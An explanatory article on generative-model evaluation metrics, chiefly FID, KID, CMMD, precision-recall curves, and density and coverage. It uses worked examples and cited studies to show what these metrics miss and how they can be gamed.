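# What FID, precision and recall can and cannot reveal about why a generative model fails

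## What is being judged when a generative model is scored on its outputs?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, speech or handwriting. Its developers start with a finite collection of real examples, which they treat as samples from a distribution over everything that could have been collected, with common things more probable than rare ones. Nobody can write this distribution down. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the aim of training as a network whose own distribution is close enough to the unknown one that people can draw new, realistic samples from the network instead.

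A simple example is MNIST, a long-used dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 9 in roughly equal numbers. A perfect generative model of MNIST would generate each digit about a tenth of the time, and its 7s would have a crossbar as often as the real writers' 7s do. Its outputs would be new images, and it would reproduce a training image only by a very unlikely coincidence.

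One way to check a model against this ideal is to measure how much probability it gives to real images held back from training. This probability cannot be computed for many models, and where it can, it is a poor guide to the quality of the images they generate. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows why with an example. If 99 per cent of an excellent model's output is replaced with white noise, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to a real image falls by at most 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100. Even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels, this quantity can differ between models by thousands, so the model can score almost as well as before while producing noise 99 times out of 100.

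In practice, people judge a generative model by its outputs. An output metric is a number computed only from a set of generated samples and a set of real ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart the two sets lie. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) calls it arguably the most widely used. Two other output metrics are precision, which measures the realism of the generated samples, and recall, which measures their variety.

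### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in stages, using a trained network called the denoiser. During training, a program adds random noise of some strength to a real image, has the network estimate the clean image, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of the estimate.

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how plausible each is. As the noise goes from heavy to light, this average changes from a blur close to the dataset mean to a nearly finished picture.

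To make a new image, the sampler (the program that calls the denoiser) starts from pure random noise and repeats one move many times. Write *x* for the current noisy image, *D* for the denoiser's estimate of the clean one, *t* for the present noise level and *t′* for the next, lower level. The simplest sampler computes

*x′* = *D* + (*t′*/*t*) (*x* − *D*).

If the noise level halves, the image moves halfway towards the estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and this repeats until the noise level reaches zero. The whole process is called a sampling run. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) describes a sampler that starts at a noise level of 80, on a scale where real images have a spread of 0.5, and finishes a small image after 35 evaluations of the denoiser. In this version the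 starting noise is the only source of randomness, but other samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step.

Guidance pushes the sampler harder towards what the user requested, say a 7. At each step the denoiser gives two estimates, one made with the request and one without. The sampler multiplies the difference between them by a guidance strength and adds the result to the estimate made without the request. At strength 1 this gives the estimate made with the request, and above 1 it deliberately overshoots that estimate. Lu's lecture notes, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), remark that the overshoot often makes outputs match the request better but moves them farther from the distribution the model learned. This shift reduces variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion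 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an older design that turns a random input into an image in a single pass through one network. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the first learns to make that harder.

### Why the comparison needs an encoder and thousands of images

Pixel distance is an unreliable way to compare generated and real images because it is sensitive to small shifts. Theis and colleagues shifted the frame of small photographs by two pixels and searched the original set for the closest match by pixel distance. The search returned a different photograph, although the shifted image looked the same to the eye. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) reports a similar problem with whole sets of images. Its experiment compared two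 sets of 2,000 real images after shifting some images in one set by up to four pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. Every metric computed on pixels scored the altered images as if they came from another distribution. The same metrics stayed steady when computed on the internal features of an image-recognition network.

An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, so that images with similar content get similar lists. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator encodes the real and generated images, estimates each set's distribution from the features, and measures how much the two distributions differ. FID uses the Inception network, which was trained to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories and produces 2,048 features per image.

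The choice of encoder matters because the comparison misses anything the encoder doesn't capture. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of an image most influenced the distance when the features came from Inception. On a dataset of portraits, those parts were typically outside the face.

Judging a generative model takes many samples. Stein and colleagues note that a person can easily tell whether one image looks real, but that judging a model as a whole is much harder. One good image of a 3 doesn't show whether the model can generate a 7. With only ten digits, a few hundred samples would reveal that one was missing. ImageNet has a thousand categories, and even with 100,000 generated images per model, or 100 per category, Stein and colleagues found it difficult to estimate variety reliably within each category.

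The other source is statistical. FID computed from a finite sample is too high on average, and the excess grows as the sample shrinks. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), FID for the same models and settings was on average 0.66 higher with 25,000 images than with 50,000, a larger difference than some published improvements. Even 50,000 samples, the usual number, can be too few. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a constructed example with 2,048 features in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

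### Fidelity, coverage and four ways to fall short

Fidelity is how realistic the generated samples are, and coverage is how much of the variety of the real data the model reproduces. Many papers call coverage "diversity", and capitalized "Coverage" is the name of a specific metric. A model can do well on one property and badly on the other, so a single distance between real and generated images doesn't show which is lacking. Vashist and colleagues write that such a number captures the size of the difference "but not its direction".

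Suppose that someone has trained a model on handwritten digits and is looking through several thousand of its outputs. Some of them may be smears, or shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9 that no one would write. These are unrealistic samples, a failure of fidelity. Or every output may be a handsome digit, but there is not a single 7 among them. This is mode dropping: the model leaves out a whole kind of real example. (A mode is a region where the data cluster, here one of the ten digits.)

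*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on MNIST that both had an FID of 49 but failed in different ways. One made good images of only some of the digits, while the other made poor images of all ten. A separate digit classifier had an average confidence of 96.7 per cent on the first model's images and 88.6 per cent on the second's.

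A model can also produce too little variety within a class, which is harder to see. For example, it might generate all ten digits in the right proportions but make every 1 upright, and counting the digits would not reveal this. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two models that had both collapsed to producing only 1s. The digit recogniser gave the same result for both, but recall was slightly higher for the model that made tilted 1s as well as straight ones.

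The remaining symptom is copying, in which the model reproduces training examples. The digits look perfect because they are copies of real people's digits. Copying is likely when the training set is small. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), image models trained on 100 or 200 pictures stored their training sets. With 500 pictures, a fifth of the model's samples were copies. With 1,000, the copying stopped, although training three times as long brought some of it back.

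Neither fidelity nor coverage captures whether a model copies its training data. Theis and colleagues point out that a lookup table holding enough training images will produce convincing pictures, and varied ones if the table is large. FID-type distances can also fail to distinguish copying from generating new samples. In a toy example from *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), one set of generated points in a plane stays close to the training points and another spreads out properly, yet their Fréchet distances to the training data are 0.11 and 0.10.

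Real models often show a mixture of these symptoms, which can be hard to tell apart. If one output in a hundred is a 7 when it should be one in ten, the model still produces 7s, but too few of them and therefore too many of something else. Sajjadi and colleagues treat it as ambiguous whether this is a loss of coverage or a surplus of unwanted samples, so they use a trade-off curve instead of two fixed numbers.

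### Symptom and fault

All four are symptoms, meaning properties of the outputs that anyone could find by comparing the generated images with the real ones, without knowing what kind of model made them. A fault is the thing in the data, the network or the sampler that produced the symptom. People confuse the two when they call mode dropping the reason a model is bad. Mode dropping describes how the model is bad, but it doesn't explain why the 7s are missing.

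A diffusion model's FID depends on its sampler as well as its trained network. Karras and colleagues took a model that others had trained on ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, with an FID of 2.07, and changed only the sampler, including the spacing of the noise levels and the arithmetic of each step. FID fell to 1.55, about a quarter below the original figure. When they also retrained the network with their improvements, it fell to 1.36. The original FID alone could not show whether the sampler, the network or the training data was limiting the model.

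Even this result needs some care, since a better sampler might work partly by compensating for the denoiser's errors. Lu's account of sampling error explains that the two are hard to separate because the denoiser's errors and the errors from taking a finite number of steps both affect the same pixels in the final image.

The same symptom can have several causes. Say that a user asks a digit model for 7s and never gets one with a crossbar. The training data may have contained hardly any, or it may have contained plenty but the denoiser's estimates are poor at the noise levels where the two forms of 7 begin to separate. It is also possible that the data and denoiser are both fine and the guidance is too strong. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, found that strong guidance early in sampling suppresses weaker modes, and the crossed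 7 would be one of those. The user sees only plain 7s in every case, but the remedy could be to collect more data, retrain the network or lower the guidance, depending on the cause.

Output metrics use only the finished images, which limits how well they can trace a symptom to its fault. We can learn more with a probe, a deliberate change to the sampling process made to see how the outputs respond. Karras and colleagues' change of sampler can serve as a probe, even if they made it for another purpose.

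An answer to "why does this model fail?" has to identify a fault precisely enough to predict what will happen when someone changes that one thing and leaves the rest alone. If guidance is causing the missing crossbars, lowering it should bring them back without retraining. If they are still missing at every guidance strength, that explanation becomes doubtful, and the denoiser and the data remain as candidates. An answer can also be partial. Learning that a failure begins in the first few sampling steps, or that no sampler setting removes it, rules out some candidates even when the exact fault is still unknown. A more exact measurement of the symptom is not an answer. Even an error-free metric showing that 0.0 per cent of the generated 7s had a crossbar would not rule out any of the three explanations.

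## What does a FID value measure, and what does it leave out?

FID treats real and generated images as two clouds of points, with each image's position given by its 2,048 Inception features. It measures only how far apart the centres of the clouds are and how differently the clouds spread out. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the metric and limited it to these two properties "for practical reasons".

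### The computation

The evaluator starts with the usual 50,000 generated images, normally 50 from each category for an ImageNet model. They run each image through the Inception network and record the 2,048 numbers from the layer just before the category predictions.

The next step reduces these numbers to two summaries. The mean, *m*, is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance, *C*, is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry records how strongly two features rise and fall together. The evaluator does this for the real images too, normally with the whole training set. If *m* and *C* describe the real images and *m′* and *C′* the generated ones, then

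FID = ‖*m* − *m′*‖² + Tr(*C* + *C′* − 2(*CC′*)^½).

The first part is the squared distance between the two means. The second part compares the covariances and is zero when they are equal. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The power ½ means a matrix square root, the table that gives *CC′* when multiplied by itself.)

FID has a geometric meaning, which Lee and Kim (2026) use to break it into parts in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*. Suppose we replace each cloud with a Gaussian one, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, that has the same mean and covariance. FID is then the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn the real cloud into the generated one. The formula takes about 2.1 million separate numbers for each set of images and returns a single number.

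### One feature, worked by hand

With only one feature, the covariance is just a variance, and the formula shrinks to

FID = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

Suppose the feature is the slant of a handwritten 1, and that in real handwriting it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model's 1s vary as much as real ones but lean 0.5 further to the right on average. Its FID is 0.5², or 0.25. A second model has the right average slant but a standard deviation of 0.5, so its 1s are too similar to each other. Its FID is also 0.25. A third has the right average but a standard deviation of 1.5, so many of its 1s slant more than almost any real one. Its FID is 0.25 as well. These are three different symptoms, and nobody could tell from the FID alone which one a model has.

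Real Inception features behave in the same way. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, shrank a cloud of real features to 0.8 of its spread, then stretched it to 1.1 times its spread, and got nearly the same FID for both. (Chen's own alternative metric adds a sign to tell the two apart.)

A fourth model draws every 1 with a slant of exactly +1 or −1, half of each. It never draws an upright 1, although upright is the most common way to write one. Its slants have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the real data, so its FID is 0.

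### Matching the mean and covariance with noise

Models like the fourth can exist with any number of features. Chen proves that for any distribution with some spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and therefore an FID of exactly 0. If the features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one such distribution. If they do, we can construct one by replacing the bell curve along each independent direction with an equal chance of being one standard deviation above or below the mean, as in the example.

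Chen also did this with pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusting them until the Inception mean and covariance of the set came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The finished images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the noise-like images got 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

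The comparison favours the noise, because the optimiser fitted it to the same reference images that Chen used to compute FID. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such noise by accident. The small sample also inflates the FID of real photographs. But taking more samples doesn't remove the underlying problem. Chen constructed a two-peaked distribution of features with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, and drew fresh samples from it. With 2,000 samples, its FID was 24.5, against 24.3 for real features. With 25,000, it was 2.00 against 1.99.

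### KID and CMMD

Two alternatives to FID compare pairs of images instead of means and covariances. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two lists of features are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average similarity between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average similarity between a real and a generated image. If the real and generated images come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

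KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, keeps the Inception features and uses a polynomial kernel of degree three. The usual estimate of KID has no upward bias in small samples and can come out slightly negative. However, this kernel compares only averages of products of up to three features. The model that only produces slants of +1 and −1 matches the bell curve on all of these, so its KID is also 0. Chen's noise images also got a slightly lower KID than the real photographs.

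CMMD takes its features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and uses a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity fades smoothly with distance. As Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, the MMD with this kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the slant example, with a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD of the fourth model is about 0.044, close to the 0.047 of the model that leans too far right, so the Gaussian kernel does detect the missing upright strokes. But CMMD compares only features, so it cannot distinguish a good image from a bad one if CLIP gives both the same features.

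### Small samples

The slant example shows why FID is biased upward in small samples. If we draw two samples of 100 from the same bell curve, their means and standard deviations will differ a little by chance. FID squares these differences, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. FID therefore averages about 0.03, although the true distance is 0.

With 2,048 features the effect is far larger. Chen compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with other real CIFAR-10 photographs and got an FID of 121.0 with 200 images in each set, 76.0 with 512, 24.3 with 2,000 and 1.99 with 25,000. An FID value therefore means little without the number of images used to compute it. A diffusion model that Chen tested with 200 images had an FID of 130.8, only about ten points worse than real photographs get at that size.

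Small samples can also reverse a ranking. Another of Chen's tests compared sets that had lost a little of their variety with sets that had lost much more, using 200 samples and features reduced to 128 dimensions. In 73 of 100 pairs, the set that had lost more got the better FID.

### The choice of encoder

FID takes its features one step before Inception assigns an ImageNet category. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) argues that the features therefore correspond almost directly to ImageNet categories. This suits portrait datasets poorly, because ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. Inception assigns many portraits to categories such as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard", and FID is most sensitive to the parts of the picture where those objects would be.

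Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing the generator. They produced 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, weighted them to make FID as low as possible, and used the weights as probabilities to draw 50,000 images. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on portraits, and by 42 to 72 per cent across five datasets. An improvement of 60 per cent would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious in the images, but the selected images were not clearly better. The same distance computed with CLIP features fell by only 4 to 11 per cent.

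A milder version of this selection can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator, the network that tells generated images from real ones, uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. On portraits, its FID and recall were similar to StyleGAN2's, but its faces had many more distortions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that information about ImageNet categories leaked into the generator through the discriminator. StyleGAN2 scored much better than Projected FastGAN when FID was computed with CLIP features, which agreed with people's ratings.

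A year later, Stein and colleagues ran the largest check against human judgement at the time. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time, asked whether it was real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers covering 41 models and four datasets. No metric they tested correlated strongly with how often people were fooled. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and about as often as GANs on portraits, yet the GANs often had the lower FID.

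Participants judged only realism, so a model could do well in this test while leaving out half its categories. Stein and colleagues checked whether the diffusion models made more realistic images at the expense of variety, and found that this didn't explain why FID disagreed with human judgments. They attributed the disagreement mainly to Inception. When they computed the distance with DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large image collection without category labels, the disagreement went away, and they recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 for all such metrics.

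Many researchers now report a DINOv2 distance alongside FID. It's a better choice for images outside ImageNet, but results from 2026 show that changing the encoder doesn't fix two other problems.

### The reference set

FID depends on which real images it uses for comparison. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 sampling steps, and compared them with six sets of real images. Image quality generally improved with more steps, according to ImageReward, an automatic rating that the study uses in place of human judgement. FID also improved when measured against two portrait datasets, but it got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain all kinds of scenes. The result for the sixth dataset was in between.

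Lee and Pak link this to how tightly the real images cluster in feature space. A measure of this density accounted for about 71 per cent of the differences between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps, although that figure comes from only six datasets and one generator. FID mostly followed precision on the compact portrait sets and recall on the three varied sets. This dependence on the dataset remained when they replaced FID with KID, or Inception with DINOv2. They advise using compact reference sets such as portraits where possible, and otherwise reporting how spread out the reference set is. Using compact sets is hard for a model that is supposed to draw anything, since good portraits are weak evidence that it draws landscapes well.

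Lee and Kim looked at where the increase on COCO came from. FID is an average squared distance, so it is the exact sum of contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space, just as the squared length of a rectangle's diagonal is the sum of the squares of its sides. They compared COCO with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps, where FID was 14.6, and found that one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 per cent of the FID. The next two accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 per cent.

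To interpret that direction, they compared it with 24 photographic concepts they had defined through CLIP. The best match was simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes with many objects to pictures of a single subject. The generated images sat towards the simple end and moved further that way as the number of steps increased. This one direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID.

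So the higher FID reflected a real difference from COCO in what the generated images showed, not in how well the model had drawn them. The label "too many single-subject pictures" is approximate, because the concepts only partly reproduce the direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). It is still much more useful to a developer than "14.6", but it doesn't explain why the model produces too many of these pictures.

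### Training a model to lower its FID

The other problem arises when developers optimize for FID. For years they did so indirectly, by trying designs and keeping those with lower values. Training on FID directly seemed impractical, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can handle perhaps a thousand.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a method called FD-loss. During training, the method keeps running averages of the mean and covariance of the generated features, which in effect cover many thousands of recent images. It computes FID from these averages but adjusts the network using only the current batch of 1,024 images. Training with the running averages lowered a small generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, while training with the current batch alone raised it to 3.84.

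Their larger models, which produce an image in a single pass, reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, while 50,000 real validation images get 1.68. The real images don't score zero because the reference is the training set, which contains different photographs. By FID, the generated images are closer to the training photographs than the real validation images are.

In a preference study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, Yang and colleagues showed pairs of three-by-three image grids and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Participants still chose the real validation images more often than those from the best generator in the study, a version with an FID of 0.77.

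In response they proposed FDr⁶, the average of six ratios, each computed with a different encoder. Each ratio divides the distance between the generated images and the training set by the distance between the validation images and the training set, so the validation images themselves score exactly 1. The encoders are Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP, which differ in both architecture and training method.

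| Images | FID | Six-encoder ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Large one-step generator, as released | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| The same, trained further against Inception | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| The same, trained further against Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| Small one-step generator, as released | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| The same, pushed to extremes on Inception metrics | 2.09 | 50.66 |

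The last row is a deliberate stress test. Its images have unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, which the ratio clearly reflects, but their FID is better than the starting model's.

Yang and colleagues say that the six-encoder ratio also depends on the choice of encoders, still uses only means and covariances, and shouldn't replace human evaluation. The ratio of 1.89 is also somewhat circular, because that model was trained against three of the six encoders. CLIP was not one of them, so it is a fairer test. Training the small generator against the same three encoders lowered its CLIP ratio from 23.30 to 9.81, which is a large improvement but still far from 1.

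Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *AdvFD* that an encoder can mislead. They learned a single noise pattern and added it to every image from an existing generator. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible. They also tracked a model as it trained against Inception. Over 25,000 steps, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4 per cent while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 per cent.

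A distance computed with a newer, better encoder than Inception can still miss visible errors. Feng and colleagues trained a generator against DINOv2 alone, and its distance from real data in DINOv2 features fell from 1.81 to 1.01 times that of real validation images. By that measure, the generator was about as good as real data. Some images had become very convincing, including one of a lizard, but a typewriter still had a layout of keys that no real typewriter would have.

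Feng and colleagues concluded that the problem is relying on one encoder, whichever it is. They trained against ten encoders at once and evaluated with a ratio averaged over 14. The ratio projects the features onto many lines and compares the distributions along each one, rather than comparing means and covariances. Their best one-step ImageNet model scores 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the previous best and 1 for real images. Using more encoders should make the ratio harder to exploit, but no set of encoders is guaranteed to capture everything a person would notice.

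### Realistic images with the wrong labels

In its usual form, FID also doesn't measure whether images match what the user asked for. It pools all the generated images together, so a digit model that draws a 3 whenever someone requests a 7, and vice versa, could have a perfect FID. Computing FID separately for each request and averaging the results would catch the swapped digits, because 3s and 7s look quite different, but this can fail when the difference that matters is small.

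*PerturbBridge* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that generate microscope images of cells after a drug treatment. The proof uses two equally common conditions. One feature carries the biological effect, which equals +*d* under the first condition and −*d* under the second. The remaining features describe general appearance, which does not depend on the condition. One model gets the appearance exactly right but always reverses the biological effect. Another always gets the effect right but shifts the appearance by a distance *a*.

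The first model's pooled FID is 0, because swapping the two halves of the data leaves the whole collection unchanged, and the second model's is *a*². When FID is computed for each condition, the first model's mean is off by 2*d*, which gives 4*d*², and the second model's FID is again *a*². With *d* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, these are 0.04 and 0.25. Whenever *a* is more than twice *d*, both versions of FID rank the first model, which is wrong every time, above the second, which is right every time.

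The proof concerns an idealised feature space and doesn't show how often real cell models fail in this way, but it is a reason to check the labels directly. The same researchers trained a classifier on real cell images to recognise how a drug acts, then ran it on generated images. It identified the requested mechanism in 77.8 per cent of images from their model and 72.2 per cent of images from an earlier model.

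### Where FID is still useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticise FID, but they still consider a very high value a reliable sign that training has failed, and they think FID works well for following a single training run. They also write that when only the settings of one model change, a lower FID generally does mean better images, drawing on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They mainly warn about comparing models with different architectures or training methods, since one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better than another. Lee and Pak found an exception to the claim about settings, because on COCO a single model's FID got worse as its images got better.

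FID is also good at detecting missing categories. Chen took two sets of real CIFAR-10 features, removed two of the ten categories from one set, and tested whether each metric could tell the sets apart with only 200 samples in each. To allow for the small sample, Chen compared each FID with the values produced by randomly reshuffling the two sets. FID detected the missing categories 93 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the eight metrics in that comparison. On a dataset of 200 categories with half of them removed, it detected the difference 94 per cent of the time.

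## How do precision and recall separate fidelity from coverage?

FID rises both when a model leaves out a category and when it adds one that doesn't belong. Sajjadi and colleagues showed this with real photographs in place of a model's output. Their reference set contained five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. One comparison set contained only four of the five, and another contained all five plus a sixth. The two had similar FIDs, although the first lacks coverage and the second includes images from a category outside the reference set.

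FID treats these errors alike because it stays the same if the real and generated images swap places. Precision and recall are not symmetric in this way. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the region of real data, and recall is the share of real samples that fall in the region of generated data. In theory, the four-category set has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, while the six-category set has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1.

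### The precision-recall curve

These shares are clear when a category is either present or absent, but less clear when a model makes every category in the wrong proportions, like the digit model that draws a 7 once in a hundred images instead of once in ten. Sajjadi and colleagues handle such cases with a curve.

Call the real distribution *P* and the model's distribution *Q*, and split each into a shared part, *μ*, and a remainder:

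*P* = *βμ* + (1 − *β*)*ν*

*Q* = *αμ* + (1 − *α*)*ν′*

Here *ν* is real data that the model misses, and *ν′* is output that the real data can't account for. If such a split exists, the model has precision *α* at recall *β*. There are many ways to choose *μ*, and the curve consists of the best pairs that any choice can give. With a finite number of categories, a formula gives these pairs directly. For any positive number *λ*,

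*α* = sum over categories of min(*λP*, *Q*), and *β* = *α*/*λ*.

So *λ* is the ratio of precision to recall, and moving it from near zero to a large value traces out the curve.

Suppose the digit model makes 7s 1 per cent of the time and each other digit 11 per cent of the time. If the shared part is everything the model makes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, because each of the other digits makes up only 10 per cent of the real data. If the shared part is all of the real data, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1, because the model makes 7s a tenth as often as they appear in the real data. The curve stays at precision 1 until recall reaches 0.91, then falls steeply to precision 0.1 at recall 1. If the model made no 7s and made the other nine digits equally often, the curve would be a rectangle with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.9.

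To estimate the curve from images, Sajjadi and colleagues encode the real and generated images with Inception, sort them all into 20 clusters, and treat the clusters as categories. They also summarise each curve with two weighted averages of precision and recall, F₈, which gives most of the weight to recall, and F₁/₈, which gives most of it to precision. For the model that makes too few 7s, the exact curve has an F₈ of 0.91 and an F₁/₈ of nearly 1.

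Twenty clusters can be too few to estimate precision and recall accurately. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) compared sets of real ImageNet photographs, each drawn from 80 categories, with a known share of categories in common. The clusters mixed categories from both sets, so the estimated curves greatly overstated the overlap. In a test with portraits, the reference set was about 60 per cent women and the comparison set was all women. The true curve drops sharply at a recall of 0.6, but the clustering method smoothed out the drop with every number of clusters tested.

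Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. The classifier can make two kinds of error, labeling a real image as generated or a generated image as real. They prove that, for the best possible classifier, precision equals *λ* times the first error rate plus the second. At *λ* = 1 this is the sum of the two rates. If the model is perfect, no classifier can do better than guessing, the rates add up to 1, and precision and recall are both 1. If the classifier never makes a mistake, both are 0. A classifier weaker than the best possible one makes more errors, so apart from sampling noise this method overestimates how good the model is.

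### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Practitioners mostly use a simpler version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019), which gives two numbers instead of a curve. It ignores proportions and checks only whether each generated image lies inside the region of the real images, and whether each real image lies inside the region of the generated ones.

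1. Encode equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each. The original version uses VGG-16, an image-recognition network, which gives 4,096 features per image.
2. For each real image *x*, find the distance *r*(*x*) to its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other real images, and draw a ball of that radius around *x*. Together, the balls are the estimated region of real data.
3. Count the generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Their share is the precision.
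4. Swap the two sets and repeat. The share of real images inside at least one ball around a generated image is the recall.

In symbols, with *N* real images *x* and *M* generated images *y*,

precision = (number of *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*(*x*) for at least one *x*) / *M*

recall = (number of *x* with ‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ *r*(*y*) for at least one *y*) / *N*.

The balls are small where images are close together and large where they are sparse. A larger *k* makes every ball bigger, which raises both precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose *k* = 3 because it rarely pushed either metric to 0 or 1 in their tests.

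### A worked example

Suppose each image has only one feature, so each ball is an interval, and *k* is 1. The real images are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, so the last is an outlier. The generated images are at 0.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 5.

| Real point | Distance to nearest real point | Interval | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5, 1.6 |
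| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 5 |

Every generated point is in at least one interval, so precision is 1. Recall uses intervals around the generated points.

| Generated point | Distance to nearest generated point | Interval | Real points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 to 1.6 | none |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 to 1.7 | none |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 2 |

Three of the four real points are covered, so recall is 3/4.

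If we remove the real point at 10, the generated point at 5 is no longer in any interval, and precision falls to 3/4. Recall rises to 1, because the point we removed was the only uncovered real point. The model has not changed, but one outlier in the real data determined whether its strangest output counted as realistic. The generated outlier at 5 also raises recall, because only its wide interval covers the real point at 2.

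*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* proposes two metrics meant to be less sensitive to outliers than precision and recall. Density measures fidelity, and Coverage measures how much of the real distribution the model covers. Both use only the balls around real images, because generated sets tend to contain more outliers than real ones. Density adds up the number of generated images in each real ball and divides the total by *k* times the number of generated images. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

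In the example, the real intervals contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 generated points, a total of 7, so Density is 7/4, or 1.75. It can exceed 1 because an image in a crowded region lies in several balls at once. Removing the real outlier lowers Density to 6/4, or 1.5, a smaller proportional drop than precision's. Coverage is 1 with or without the outlier. Unlike recall, however, it counts the real point at 10 as covered by the generated point at 5, which is far from it.

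One advantage of Density and Coverage is that we can calculate what a perfect model should score. Its Density averages exactly 1. Each near neighbour of a real image is equally likely to be real or generated, and the image goes uncovered only if its *k* nearest neighbours are all real. With many samples, Coverage therefore averages about 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*, which is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and 0.97 when *k* is 5, the recommended setting.

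By the same reasoning, for the model that makes too few 7s, only about one in eleven images near a real 7 is generated, so with *k* = 5 about 62 per cent of real 7s are uncovered. Overall Coverage falls to about 0.92. Nearest-neighbour recall would fall much less, because the balls around the few generated 7s grow to fill the gaps.

### What truncation does to the two numbers

To check that precision and recall match what people see, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used truncation, which trades variety for quality after training. Truncation draws a GAN's random input from nearer the centre of its range, where the model has had the most training. StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, first converts the random input to an intermediate list of numbers, and truncation usually moves this list towards its average. Without truncation, StyleGAN's portraits vary widely but some are distorted, while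 full truncation produces almost the same face every time.

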